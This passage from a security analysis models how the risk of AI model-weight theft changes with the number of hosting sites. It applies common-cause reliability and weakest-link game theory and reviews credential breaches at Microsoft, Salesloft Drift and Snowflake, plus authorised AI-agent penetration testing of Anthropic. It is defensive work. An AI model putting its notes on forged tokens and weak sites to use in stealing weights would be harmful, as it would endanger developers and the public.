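That is about 91% for 10 sites, 95% for 20 and 98% for 50. With a β of 10%, the top of the IEC range, a single site's local risk would be nine times the shared risk, and adding sites would increase the total almost in proportion to their number.

If shared causes dominate in a large fleet, β must be far above the usual values for pumps and generators. It may be that high, because sites that serve a model can run identical software, and an attacker may deliberately look for a flaw or a credential that works at all of them. Generators mostly fail from their own faults, and nobody is trying to make them all fail. But machinery data can't show whether β is 90% or 99% for these sites, and in a fleet of 50 that difference determines whether shared or site-specific causes pose the larger risk. Evidence about how intruders get into cloud systems is a better guide.

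### When nobody knows p

Sites can be correlated through their owner's uncertainty as well as through their equipment. If an owner does not know how secure its standard design is, news about one site is evidence about the others.

Suppose an owner runs 50 sites of the same design and thinks the design is equally likely to be good or poor. Each site's annual chance of compromise, p, is 0.1% if the design is good and 1.9% if it is poor. For either value of p, the sites fail independently. The chance of at least one compromise in a year is then 4.9% if the design is good and 61.7% if it is poor, which averages to 33.3%. This is lower than the 39.5% chance if p were known to be 1%, the average of its two possible values.

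Like a shared cause, the uncertainty lowers the total because it concentrates the expected compromises in one of the two cases. If an intruder then compromises one site, the owner should raise the chance that the design is poor from 50% to 95%. The estimated yearly risk at each other site rises from 1% to 1.81%, although nothing has happened there. The sites therefore fail the test for independence, because learning about one changes the estimate for another.

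Reliability engineers handle this kind of uncertainty by treating the failure rate itself as unknown. Pandey describes a method that uses the gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. Two numbers, a and b, summarise what the analyst knows from a group of similar components. After N failures of one component in an observation time T, the estimate of its failure rate is:

(a + N) / (b + T)

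In effect, the analyst starts by assuming that the component has already had *a* failures over a time *b*. In Pandey's example, which uses data on eight components, *a* is 0.907 and *b* is 0.7485 million hours. One component had no failures in 1.12 million hours. Its record alone would give a failure rate of zero, but the method gives 0.48 failures per million hours. Another had seven failures in 1.69 million hours, and the method lowers its rate from 4.1 to 3.2 per million hours.

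A new data centre with a clean record should get similar treatment. The owner's experience at other sites is relevant if they are like the new one. If the new site has a different landlord or an unfamiliar design, that experience is less relevant and the owner should be more uncertain about q.

Learning more about p changes only the estimated risk, whereas removing a physical common cause, such as a shared password, changes the risk itself. The owner still has reason to investigate despite the lower figure of 33.3%, because the risk is 61.7% if the design is poor. Carefully testing a few sites would give the owner information about all 50, and if the design turned out to be poor, the same repair might work at every site.

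### Whether the shared risk grows with the fleet

The floor model assumes that c stays the same when the owner adds sites. This assumption is the easiest part of the model to dispute, since a larger fleet usually needs more administrators, suppliers and management software.

Suppose each new site brings in a few people who can reach the weights anywhere in the fleet, and that their access adds a further 0.05% a year to the illustrative risk. A theft through one of them would expose every site, so it looks like a shared cause. But the number of such people grows with n, so the risk grows in proportion, just as a local risk does. If d is the amount each site adds in this way, the crossover moves from c/q to:

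n = c / (q + d)

With c still at 5% for the original systems, that is about 71 sites instead of 250. Going from 20 sites to 200 now raises the total from 6.3% to 17.4%. The chance of a first theft depends much more on how many separate opportunities the thief has than on how many sites each opportunity would open.

An owner can limit d by controlling who gets access. At SL3, RAND recommends that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights and no more than 50 have direct access to them on an isolated network. Neither limit rises with the number of sites. Some of the experts RAND consulted said the weights could not be secure unless the number of authorised people fell to roughly the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. If the stricter group is right, a fleet that authorises more people with every region has a serious problem even if its buildings are very secure.

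In the shock model, the risk from software flaws grows nearly in proportion to the number of sites when the fleet is small, then levels off as the fleet gets large. Suppose a serious flaw appears once every ten years on average (ν = 0.1), and each of n sites has a 5% chance (r = 0.05) of still being exposed when attackers try to use it. The expected number of incidents per year is ν(1 − (1 − r)ⁿ), or 0.005 for one site, 0.040 for ten, 0.064 for 20 and 0.092 for 50. It can never exceed 0.1, the rate at which the flaws appear.

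How quickly sites install fixes determines where the curve flattens. If no site can install a fix in time, r is 1 and the first site already carries the full risk. RAND's SL3 calls for critical updates on production systems within seven days, which should lower r. Faster updates reduce the risk for a fleet of any size, but they also make the remaining risk more sensitive to the number of sites, because a larger fleet is more likely to include a site that updates late.

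The value of c could also fall, because a bigger company can afford a better security team and may have time to protect its other sites after one is attacked. Whether growing companies actually use their resources this way is an empirical question that can't be settled with the floor model.

Total risk may jump most when a new site belongs to a new common-cause group, which could happen if the owner adds a second cloud provider with its own administrators and control software. Under the original illustrative figures, 20 sites in one group have a total risk of 5.4%. A 21st site in the same group adds about 0.02 percentage points. If that site is instead the first in a separate group with its own 5% shared risk, the total rises to 10.1%, an increase about 250 times as large.

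That comparison assumes the two groups have nothing in common. If most of the original 5% came from the owner's staff and keys, and these also control the new site, the owner has already counted most of the new site's shared risk. Only the risk from the second provider is new.

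## When the attacker picks the site: weakest-link, total-effort and best-shot models

The models so far treat a compromise much like a pump failure, which can strike any site at a steady rate, but a deliberate thief chooses which site to attack. Suppose a thief can make only one attempt a year and every site is equally strong. The attempt has the same chance of success whether the fleet has ten sites or a thousand. A larger fleet is at greater risk from this thief only if it includes a weaker site, or if the owner has less protection available for each site. Economists and game theorists have studied both effects.

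### The lowest, the sum or the highest

Economists traditionally assumed that a group's protection is the sum of what its members contribute. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the group's protection equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest. *Suicide Terrorism and the Weakest Link* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2009) recounts Hirshleifer's example of the weakest-link rule, a circular island where each resident builds a stretch of dike. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so making any other stretch higher doesn't help.

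Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer systems. Each party i makes an effort xᵢ, a function F combines the efforts, and the system works with probability P(F(x)). More of F always helps, but each further unit helps less than the one before. The rules differ only in F:

Total effort: F = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Weakest link: F = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Best shot: F = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

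All three apply somewhere in a fleet. Secrecy across sites follows the weakest-link rule, because a thief can take the weights from whichever site has the poorest protection. The work of a central security team is closer to total effort. Each engineer who improves the software that every site runs adds to one pool of protection, and every site benefits. Barriers inside a site roughly follow the best-shot rule if the thief has to pass all of them, since the strongest decides who gets through. (Independent layers of different kinds can do better than the strongest one alone.)

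Suppose site A has barriers of strength 9 and 3, and site B has barriers of strength 6 and 5. Each site is as strong as its strongest barrier, so site A's strength is 9 and site B's is 6. The fleet is only as strong as its weakest site, so its strength is 6. A third barrier of strength 8 would add nothing at site A, but at site B it would raise the fleet's strength to 8. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) describes the same structure with the roles reversed: to cut off a destination in a network, an attacker must block at least one node on every path to it.

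The rule for a fleet also depends on the owner's goal. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) point out that a document on a censorship-resistant network stays public as long as one node holding it survives. Keeping a model available is likewise a best-shot problem, but keeping it secret on the same machines is a weakest-link problem.

### How much effort each party makes

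Several companies may protect one fleet, and each has its own reasons to spend or save. In Varian's model, party i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort. It chooses its effort to maximise:

P(F(x))vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

A party acting alone adds effort until one more unit would cost more than it is worth. It stops where P′(x) = cᵢ/vᵢ, with P′(x) being the rate at which the probability of success rises with effort. If, for illustration, P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), the party stops when the chance of failure has fallen to cᵢ/vᵢ.

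Suppose a developer has a cost-to-value ratio of 0.1, and a company that hosts one of its sites has a ratio of 0.25 because it would lose less from a theft. Under total effort or best shot, the developer works until the chance of failure is 10%. The host would have stopped at 25%, so it does nothing and relies on the developer. Under weakest link, the host stops at 25%, and so does the developer, because its extra effort would not reduce the chance of failure. The two could also settle at any lower level of equal effort, since neither gains by exceeding the other. Varian treats the 25% outcome as the likely one because both prefer it.

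An advantage of the weakest-link rule is that nobody can leave the work to others. In experiments, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot, as the theory predicts. But a developer that rents sites from several hosts still gets only the level of security that suits the host with the least to lose.

Varian also shows why requiring the host to compensate the developer for every loss may not solve this problem. A weakest-link system needs effort from both, but a fully compensated developer has no reason to make any. A negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it fell below a standard of care set by a court, works better. A hosting contract that sets minimum security measures and penalises a host for missing them follows the same logic.

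### Variation between sites

In Varian's Fact 5, weakest-link systems become less reliable as the number of parties grows. This seems to conflict with Fact 7, in which their reliability is the same regardless of the number of parties.

Facts 5 and 7 differ because the parties' costs differ in one and not in the other. In Fact 5, every party gains the same amount if the system works but has its own cost of effort. The party with the highest cost makes the least effort and sets the level for everyone. A larger group is more likely to include someone whose costs are very high, so its reliability tends to fall. In Fact 7, all the parties are identical, so the lowest level of effort is the same whether there are two of them or a hundred.

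The table uses the same illustrative P, with a value of 1 for each party. The costs either vary evenly between 0.1 and 0.3 or are all 0.2. Each entry is the average chance that the system fails.

| Parties | Weakest link, costs differ | Weakest link, costs equal | Total effort, costs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.3% | 20% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 28.2% | 20% | 11.8% |
| 100 | 29.8% | 20% | 10.2% |

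Adding parties improves security under total effort, because the party with the lowest cost does all the work, but under the weakest-link rule it reduces security only when the parties differ.

A company that controls its whole fleet can avoid part of this problem by requiring the same effort at every site. In Varian's model, the best common effort depends on the average cost, which doesn't tend to rise as the group grows. But sites built to one standard still differ because staff make mistakes, building layouts vary and some managers are more careful than others.

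Order statistics, the mathematics of the smallest and largest values in a sample, describe how weak the weakest site is likely to be. If F(s) is now the chance that a single site's strength is s or less, and the sites vary independently, the chance that the weakest of n sites has a strength of s or less is:

1 − (1 − F(s))ⁿ

This has the same form as the earlier formula for at least one compromise among n sites. If site strengths are normally distributed, the weakest of 10 sites is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The table applies this to illustrative strengths with a mean of 100.

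| Sites | Weakest site, in standard deviations below the mean | Its strength if the standard deviation is 10 | Its strength if the standard deviation is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 84.6 | 92.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 74.9 | 87.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 67.6 | 83.8 |

The weakest site in a fleet of 1,000 is almost as strong as the weakest in a fleet of 10 if the sites in the larger fleet vary half as much in strength.

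Suppose an attack on a site of average strength has a 1% chance of success, and the chance triples for every ten points a site falls below the average. If site strength has a standard deviation of 10, an attack on a site with the expected strength of the weakest one has a 5.4% chance of success when there are 10 sites, 16% when there are 100 and 35% when there are 1,000. A hundredfold increase in sites therefore raises the risk about six and a half times. With a standard deviation of 5, the same increase raises it only from 2.3% to 5.9%.

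The bell curve probably understates how often sites are extremely weak. A site where someone has left a maintenance account open may be much weaker than the ordinary spread suggests. If 1% of sites have such a blunder, a fleet of 10 has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one, and a fleet of 100 has a 63% chance. Grossklags and colleagues use the same calculation to show how fragile cooperation is in a large weakest-link group. If each member has even a small chance of making no effort, at least one almost certainly will make none, which leaves the others little reason to make an effort.

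An owner can exclude the weakest sites by refusing to load the weights at a site until it passes a security test. If the test is accurate and the pass mark is 80, the weakest site has a strength of at least 80, however many sites there are. This rule works only for copies the owner knows about.

RAND's warning about additional, less secure copies fits the weakest-link model. Suppose a company has 100 tested sites, each with a strength of at least 80, and a researcher copies the weights to an ordinary server with a strength of 40. The number of locations rises by 1%, but the strength of the fleet falls to 40, and spending more on the tested sites can't raise it. At SL2, RAND accepts that a company's internal network may hold untracked copies, but applies the same security requirements to them.

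### More routes to a single prize

A larger fleet can be at greater risk even if all its sites are identical, so variation between sites is not the whole explanation. In Fact 7, each new party adds value as well as costs, so the benefit of a reliable system grows as fast as the cost of providing it. Model weights, by contrast, are a single secret, so each new site adds a place to defend without adding anything new to steal.

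Varian's model can be adapted to this case. Let V be the value of keeping the weights secret, and suppose the owner makes the same effort x at each of n identical sites, at a cost of c per unit per site. The owner then maximises:

V × P(x) − ncx

With the same illustrative P, the chance of failure at the optimal level of effort is nc/V, which is proportional to the number of sites. In the table, V is 1,000 times c. The table compares an owner who chooses the best budget for each fleet with one who keeps the budget that was best for 10 sites.

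| Sites | Best total budget | Chance of failure with that budget | Chance of failure with the budget fixed at 46c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46c | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 78c | 2% | 10% |
| 100 | 230c | 10% | 63% |

As the first owner goes from 10 sites to 100, it spends five times as much in total but half as much per site, and accepts ten times the risk. The second owner's risk grows much faster, rising tenfold between 10 sites and 20 as the effort at each site halves. The increase is this steep because of the illustrative curve, but any fixed budget leaves less for each site as sites are added if the owner has to spend it site by site.

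Adding sites does not dilute every kind of security spending. A fix to shared software costs about the same to write for 100 sites as for 10. Guards have to be paid for at each site, but a cloud provider may already employ them for its other customers. Dilution is probably worst where scarce experts have to inspect sites in person or investigate alarms one by one.

The calculation so far treats the thief's effort as fixed. Paarporn and Marden present a game in which both sides decide how to divide a limited budget. The defender has an average budget of X and the attacker has an average budget of Y, and whoever commits more to a site wins it, with ties going to the defender. The attacker needs one site and the defender needs all n. When both play as well as they can, the chance of a breach is:

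nY / 2X, if X is at least nY

1 − X / 2nY, if X is less than nY

If, for example, the defender has 100 times the attacker's budget, the chance of a breach is 5% with 10 sites, 10% with 20, 50% with 100 and 75% with 200. To hold the chance at 5%, the defender needs ten times the attacker's budget for every site, so the defender's total budget has to grow in proportion to the number of sites.

The number of sites matters here because there is a single prize, which the defender loses if any site falls. Paarporn and Marden also analyze an ordinary contest, in which each site holds a separate prize and both sides try to win as much total value as possible. With the same hundredfold advantage, the defender in that contest keeps 99.5% of the value on average, regardless of the number of sites. When losing one site means losing everything, the defender does only as well as if the attacker's budget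 were n times as large.

These budgets are already set aside, so neither side saves anything by using less. In Arce and colleagues' model of terrorism, by contrast, both sides pay for whatever they use. The attacker strikes at most one target, and sometimes none. If the defender protects all targets equally, the most it can profitably spend on each is the value of a successful defence divided by n. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, find a worse result for the defender in a similar contest. With many fronts, its expected gain falls to zero even if it has an advantage at each one, and it sometimes puts up no defence.

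A defender with few enough sites may be able to deter attacks altogether. Varian also models a case where the chance of failure depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. The defender pays c per unit of effort and values success at v, while the attacker pays d per unit and values success at w. If c/v is smaller than d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If c/v is larger, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking.

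Varian's defender protects one system. An owner who has to match that effort at n sites pays nc instead of c, while the thief still pays d to attack one of them. The attacker therefore gives up only if:

n < (d/w) / (c/v)

If the thief's cost-to-value ratio is 50 times the owner's, for example, the limit is 50 sites. The limit would vary among real attackers, because they value the weights differently and do not know exactly what an attack will cost. The formula still shows how a fleet could grow too large for its defences to deter a particular attacker. A more valuable model lowers the limit if w rises faster than v, which may happen when a government wants the weights for military reasons that matter less to the company.

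Grossklags and colleagues also study a case that is easier for defenders, which they call the weakest-target game. An attacker who wants any computer for sending spam takes the least protected one and leaves the others unharmed, so each owner only has to be slightly better protected than somebody else. This does not help a company that owns all the targets. If strong security at its Stockholm site leads a thief to steal from its Cape Town site instead, the company still loses the model.

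### Whether attackers can find the weakest site

Variation between sites helps a thief only if the thief can tell them apart. Some criminals are good at this. Böhme and Moore (2010) describe how, after UK banks replaced signatures with PINs for card payments, fraud fell in shops but rose sharply at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card present. The banks had expected some of this change, but not its speed.

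Böhme and Moore call this pattern the iterated weakest link and model it as a game in rounds. A defender faces 25 possible attacks and has only a rough idea of what each would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest undefended attack, if it is profitable. The defender can then block that attack before the next round.

In the model's example, the asset is worth $1 million and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. With no uncertainty, the defender blocks 11 attacks at the start and none succeed. With moderate uncertainty, it does best to block nine and wait to see where the attacker strikes. Attacks then succeed in 6.1% of rounds, compared with 2.4% if the defender had to choose all its defences in advance. However, waiting raises the return on its security spending from 31% to 53%. With high uncertainty, a defender who has to choose in advance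 blocks nothing, while one who can react starts with three to seven defences.

Waiting makes sense in this game because each loss is only 2.5% of the asset's value. An owner of model weights can't wait to learn from the first theft, because that theft may expose the whole secret. The owner has to learn from failed attempts and hired testers instead. At SL3, RAND calls for continuous penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, and for an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code.

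The weakest point is also easier to find in card fraud than in weight theft. Fraudsters can try thousands of cards, and a refused payment does them little harm. Someone trying to steal model weights may get only a few attempts before the owner notices. An outsider may not even know which regions hold a copy, as with AWS's global routing.

A thief who knows only roughly how strong each site is gets part of the advantage. Suppose the thief's estimates and the sites' true strengths both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r between them. On average, the true strength of the site that looks weakest is r times as far below the mean as that of the weakest site. The table shows how this affects the thief's choice among 100 sites, using the earlier standard deviation of 10.

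| Thief's knowledge | Average strength of the chosen site | Chance of success at that strength |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (r = 1) | 74.9 | 16% |
| Partial (r = 0.5) | 87.5 | 4% |
| None (r = 0) | 100 | 1% |

A thief who knows nothing about the 100 sites can make up for it by trying several. If the thief can probe ten without being detected, the weakest of them will have a strength of 84.6 on average, the same as the weakest site in a fleet of ten. Without shared alarms, each new site gives the thief another place to try. Detecting the first probe and warning the other sites removes most of this advantage.

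If the thief sometimes picks the wrong site, the owner should not spend everything on the weakest one. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to the original paper, gives a formula for cases between the weakest link and the sum. It ranks the efforts from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

F = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In a pure weakest-link system, the weakest site's weight, w₁, is 1 and the other weights are zero. If a thief picks the weakest site 60% of the time, the next weakest 30% of the time and the third weakest 10% of the time, the weights are roughly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Improving the weakest site is still the best use of a small sum, but the second and third weakest are also worth attention.

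Decoys make the thief's estimates less reliable. Grossklags and colleagues find that in the weakest-target game, the best plan for the group is to leave one machine unprotected to draw the attack. They suggest using a honeypot, a system built to be broken into while defenders watch. RAND also includes honeypots at SL3. To protect model weights, a honeypot would have to look like a poorly defended site but hold false weights. A larger fleet gives the owner more places to hide one.

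Hiding the differences between sites does not make up for spreading a budget thinly across them. In Paarporn and Marden's game, the attacker picks one site at random and spends all its resources there, while the defender protects every site equally. No site is weaker than the others, but the chance of a breach still rises in proportion to the number of sites until it reaches 50%.

Keeping the sites secret also does little against insiders. Grossklags and colleagues argue that a disgruntled employee may find it very easy to work out how to do the most damage with the least effort. RAND advises owners at SL3 to assume that some attackers will have spent more time researching a system than its developers did. An intruder with a stolen staff account may be able to read the owner's list of sites and security test results, which would bring r close to 1.

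## Signing keys and credentials that open a whole fleet

The right credential may work at every site, so a thief who has it doesn't need to know which site is weakest. Large clouds have too many machines for each to keep its own list of users and passwords. Providers therefore run a central identity service, where people and programs log in, and set up their other machines to trust it.

### How a machine decides whom to trust

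When someone logs in, the identity service checks their password or other proof and issues a token, a short piece of data that records who the holder is, which customer they belong to and when the token expires. The service signs the token with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one, so the service can share that key freely.

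A machine that receives a token uses the public key to confirm that the signature is genuine, and reads the token to confirm that it is still valid and applies to the right customer and service. In many designs the machine never contacts the identity service to confirm that it issued the token, because doing so every time would be slow.

This design can keep the private key in very few places, however large the cloud becomes. A new machine needs only the public key, which is worthless to a thief. But anyone who steals the private key can write tokens in any user's name, and every machine that trusts the key will accept them, whether there are ten machines or ten thousand. In the floor model, the theft of a signing key belongs in c, the risk that doesn't change with the number of sites. (Some simpler systems sign and check with the same secret. Every machine then holds a copy, and the chance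 of losing the secret does grow with the fleet.)

The same kind of check often protects model weights. A cloud can store the weights as encrypted files, while a separate service releases the decryption key to approved programs. If the storage service and the key service both rely on tokens, a thief with a forged token can get the weights without breaking the encryption.

### Microsoft's 2016 key

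*Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, describes one such theft in detail. Hackers linked to the Chinese government used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to forge tokens for its email service. They got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

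Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It was replacing keys of this type by hand, but stopped replacing them altogether that year after the manual process led to a major outage. No alert warned staff that an old key was still active. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the software that checked tokens let it open business and government mailboxes too. With both the key and the flaw, the hackers could read essentially any mailbox on the service worldwide.

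Nobody outside the group knows how it got the key. By March 2024, Microsoft had confirmed none of its 46 hypotheses. Microsoft suspects a link to a 2021 intrusion, in which the same group used the compromised device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had just bought. If that is right, the group had the key for about two years before anyone noticed.

The State Department noticed the intrusion first, on 15 June 2023, a month after the earliest activity Microsoft had dated. Its staff had written their own alert using a log that Microsoft sold only as part of a premium package, and British victims didn't have that log. Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June. The hackers lost access almost at once and turned to phishing, but they kept the emails they had already copied.

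The outcome would have been the same if Microsoft had stored the mailboxes in half as many data centres, because every mailbox would still have trusted the key. The number of victims also understates the key's reach, since the hackers chose about 500 mailboxes but could have opened almost any.

In 31 days, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model at about 3 megabits a second, less than many high-definition video streams use. RAND's example cap of 400 kilobytes an hour would let out only about 0.03% of the model in that time. But a thief who can forge an administrator's token may be able to raise a cap set in software, which is a good reason to enforce the limit in hardware, as RAND asks at SL4.

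### A missing check in Entra

Two years later, a researcher found a way to get similar reach without stealing a key. The flaw was in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service for organisations, which gives each customer its own directory of users and permissions. *One Token to rule them all* (2025), the researcher's own account, explains that Microsoft's internal services use special tokens to act on behalf of a customer's users, and that an old interface to the directories failed to check which customer these tokens came from. With a token from a test directory, the researcher could have become an administrator in almost any other customer's directory, and from there reached that customer's email, files and cloud machines.

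The researcher reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had a fix running worldwide three days later. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had abused the flaw, but this is only moderately reassuring because issuing these tokens left no log entry. Reading a directory through the old interface left none either, although changing a directory usually did. The account also gives no date for when the flaw first appeared, so readers can't tell from it how long the flaw went undetected.

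Separate signing keys might have limited the attack, though halving the number of data centres would again have made no difference. Microsoft's national clouds, which are separate versions of its services for particular countries or governments, sign tokens with their own keys. The researcher thought an attack on them from the public cloud would probably have failed, but couldn't test this without access to a national cloud. Within a single national cloud, the attack would probably have worked.

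Sharing made the fix quick. Microsoft corrected one interface, and all its customers were safe from the flaw without doing anything.

### Suppliers that hold other companies' tokens

A company that gives each customer a separate credential can still lose all the credentials at once. Customers of Salesloft, a sales software company, connect its AI chat agent, Drift, to their sales databases at Salesforce. The connection uses OAuth tokens, which let one program use an account on another service without its password. According to Google's Threat Intelligence Group, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce customers from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August.

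CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. According to the security company Field Effect, Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August, 11 days after the first known theft, and revoked the connections the next day. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves also had tokens for Drift's email product, which gave them limited access to some Google Workspace accounts.

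The number of buildings that housed Salesforce's databases didn't matter here. If half as many customers had connected Drift, there would probably have been about half as many victims. But if every customer had held a copy of the same secret, it would have leaked whether 700 had connected or half that many.

Similar thefts followed in 2026. Attackers used one credential belonging to ConnectWise's cloud backup product to sign in to the Microsoft 365 systems of 173 customers, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Compromised ConnectWise Credential to Sign In* (2026). A larger case involved LiteLLM, a software package that connects programs to AI models. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* (August 2026) linked this case to more than 2,500 organisations. A tampered security scanner exposed the cloud keys of those who installed the package, and terabytes of data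 leaked online. Because the stolen keys were valid, the thieves did not need to attack the cloud providers' data centres.

### Snowflake and separately stolen passwords

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other businesses. In spring 2024, thieves copied data from many of its customers, including AT&T and Ticketmaster. They logged in to customers' accounts with passwords that malware had collected from many different computers, in some cases years earlier. These accounts didn't require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The thefts at first looked like the result of a break-in at Snowflake itself, but Mandiant, a security company that investigated, found no evidence of one. The first known access was in mid-April, and Mandiant recognised the wider campaign in late May. Mandiant and Snowflake told about 165 organisations that they might have been exposed.

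In this case the number of copies does affect the risk. Snowflake had just under 10,000 customers, and roughly 1.7% of them may have lost data. Suppose an owner had kept a copy of one secret in each of 20 such accounts, each with its own password and an independent 1.7% chance of theft. The chance of at least one copy being stolen would have been about 29%. With ten accounts it would have been about 16%, so halving the number of accounts would have nearly halved the risk.

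The accounts were not entirely independent, though. Snowflake let customers decide whether to require a second proof of identity, and many didn't require one. A single Snowflake rule requiring it everywhere would have lowered the risk for every customer, much as one repair might protect all 50 sites in the earlier example of a poor shared design.

A rough way to tell the two patterns apart is to count victims per stolen credential. The ConnectWise credential gave access to 173 organisations. The Hacker News' *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers took over more accounts than there were victim organisations. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) reports that an attacker used that many accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code, to run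 a password-stealing program in at least 1,806 projects. An attacker who needs at least one account per victim can reach more victims when there are more accounts to try.

These cases show that β can be close to 1 for some kinds of attack on cloud systems. They don't show how often thieves use shared credentials, because a theft with hundreds of victims is more likely to become public than a break-in at one company's server room.

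### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral used its AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's internal systems, under a programme that rewards people who find flaws (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). Anthropic said the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into its own software. They then tried business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours.

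They reached meeting transcripts, salary details and staff messages. Anthropic confirmed that they had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached model weights, source code or users' conversations. The Chinese news site Ifeng's *AI Startup Cathedral Says It Breached Anthropic's Internal Systems Within 12 Hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day.

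The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral called it a wake-up call for American companies, while Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications and hadn't disclosed everything it did. Alex Stamos, head of security at the coding company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post. He thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

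The episode suggests that Anthropic keeps its business systems at least partly separate from its weights. It doesn't show how strong the separation is, because Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible, and a spy would have kept going. Staff messages could help a spy learn who can access the weights and how they log in.

Connecting fewer outside products to the company's systems might have kept Cathedral out, but serving Claude from half as many sites would not have. The number of connected products probably depends more on how many staff a company has than on how many regions it serves.

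### Keys for each region

After the Microsoft theft, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers limit what each key can open, for example by giving each customer a separate one. A fleet could similarly use a separate key for each region. Whether this protects model weights depends on where the owner keeps the keys.

The table compares four arrangements for 35 regions that all hold the weights. For illustration, each place that stores keys has an independent 0.1% annual chance of theft, and a thief takes every key stored there. Here β is the share of a region's key-theft risk that comes from thefts exposing every region.

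| Arrangement | Chance that a thief can open at least one region | Average number of regions exposed per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key, kept in one place | 0.1% | 0.035 | 1 |
| One key, with a copy in every region | 3.4% | 1.2 | 1 |
| 35 different keys, all kept in one place | 0.1% | 0.035 | 1 |
| 35 different keys, each kept in its own region | 3.4% | 0.035 | 0 |

For customers' email, the number of exposed regions matters most, so keeping a different key in each region is much better than copying one key everywhere, and it avoids losing every mailbox at once. Every region holds the same model weights, so a thief needs to open only one. On that measure, separate regional keys are no better than copies of a single key, and about 34 times worse than one key in one place. The Board's advice suits data that differs from customer to customer, but it doesn't carry over directly to many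 copies of one secret.

Regional keys do help if some regions hold no weights. Suppose only ten of the 35 regions hold a copy and the others pass requests on to them. If one key is copied everywhere, stealing it from any region still exposes the weights, so the risk remains 3.4%. With regional keys, only a theft in one of the ten exposes them, and the risk falls to 1.0%.

Drift's customers fit the third row, since they had separate tokens but one supplier held them all. Deriving many narrow keys from one secret has a similar limit, because a thief who steals the secret can derive every key, even though a single derived key is of little use. AWS derives keys this way for each customer, and the Board notes that each resulting signature can authorise only one specific action.

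Separating keys by purpose probably protects weights better than separating them by place. Suppose four percentage points of the earlier illustrative c of 5% come from credentials that staff use for everyday work such as email and personnel records. If the owner puts the weights behind a separate identity system that rejects those credentials, c falls to 1%. The total yearly risk for 20 sites falls from 5.4% to 1.4%, and β falls from 99.6% to 98%. Local risks now overtake the shared risk at about 50 sites instead of 250, so the number of sites matters more when an owner protects its keys better.

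Separating keys works only if every machine checks the separation properly. Microsoft had intended to keep consumer and business keys apart, but the software that checked tokens didn't always distinguish between them. Microsoft also used several code libraries for the checks, which made the rules harder to apply uniformly and to fix afterwards. The Board recommends using the same library everywhere. Using several libraries would also give a thief more flaws to choose from, as would running different software at different sites.

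### Short lifetimes

A stolen key is useful only until the owner replaces it. Suppose a thief needs D days between stealing a key and using it, the owner replaces keys every L days, and the theft is equally likely at any point in a key's life. The chance that the key still works is:

1 − D/L, or zero if D is more than L

If D is ten days, a key replaced once a year still works 97% of the time. With monthly replacement, which the Board gives as an example of good practice, it works 67% of the time, and with weekly replacement it never works. If Microsoft had replaced its keys monthly, a key stolen in 2021 would have been useless in 2023.

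Owners also have to cancel keys and tokens that they know have leaked. Attackers used a leaked LiteLLM master key that nobody had revoked to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious software release, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). An attack on Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, exposed all its users' live tokens and forced it to shut down services, according to The Hacker News' *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (2026). Those tokens would have been much less useful to the attackers if they had expired within minutes.

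Short token lifetimes protect model weights less well than they protect a mailbox, because a thief needs to copy the weights only once, while a spy may want to read the mailbox for months. The special tokens in the Entra case lasted 24 hours, and nobody could cancel them sooner. A thief can copy a one-terabyte model in that time at about 12 megabytes a second, which is slow for a data centre. Where possible, Google goes beyond short lifetimes by recording every token it issues and checking tokens against that record, so a forged token fails even if its signature is valid.

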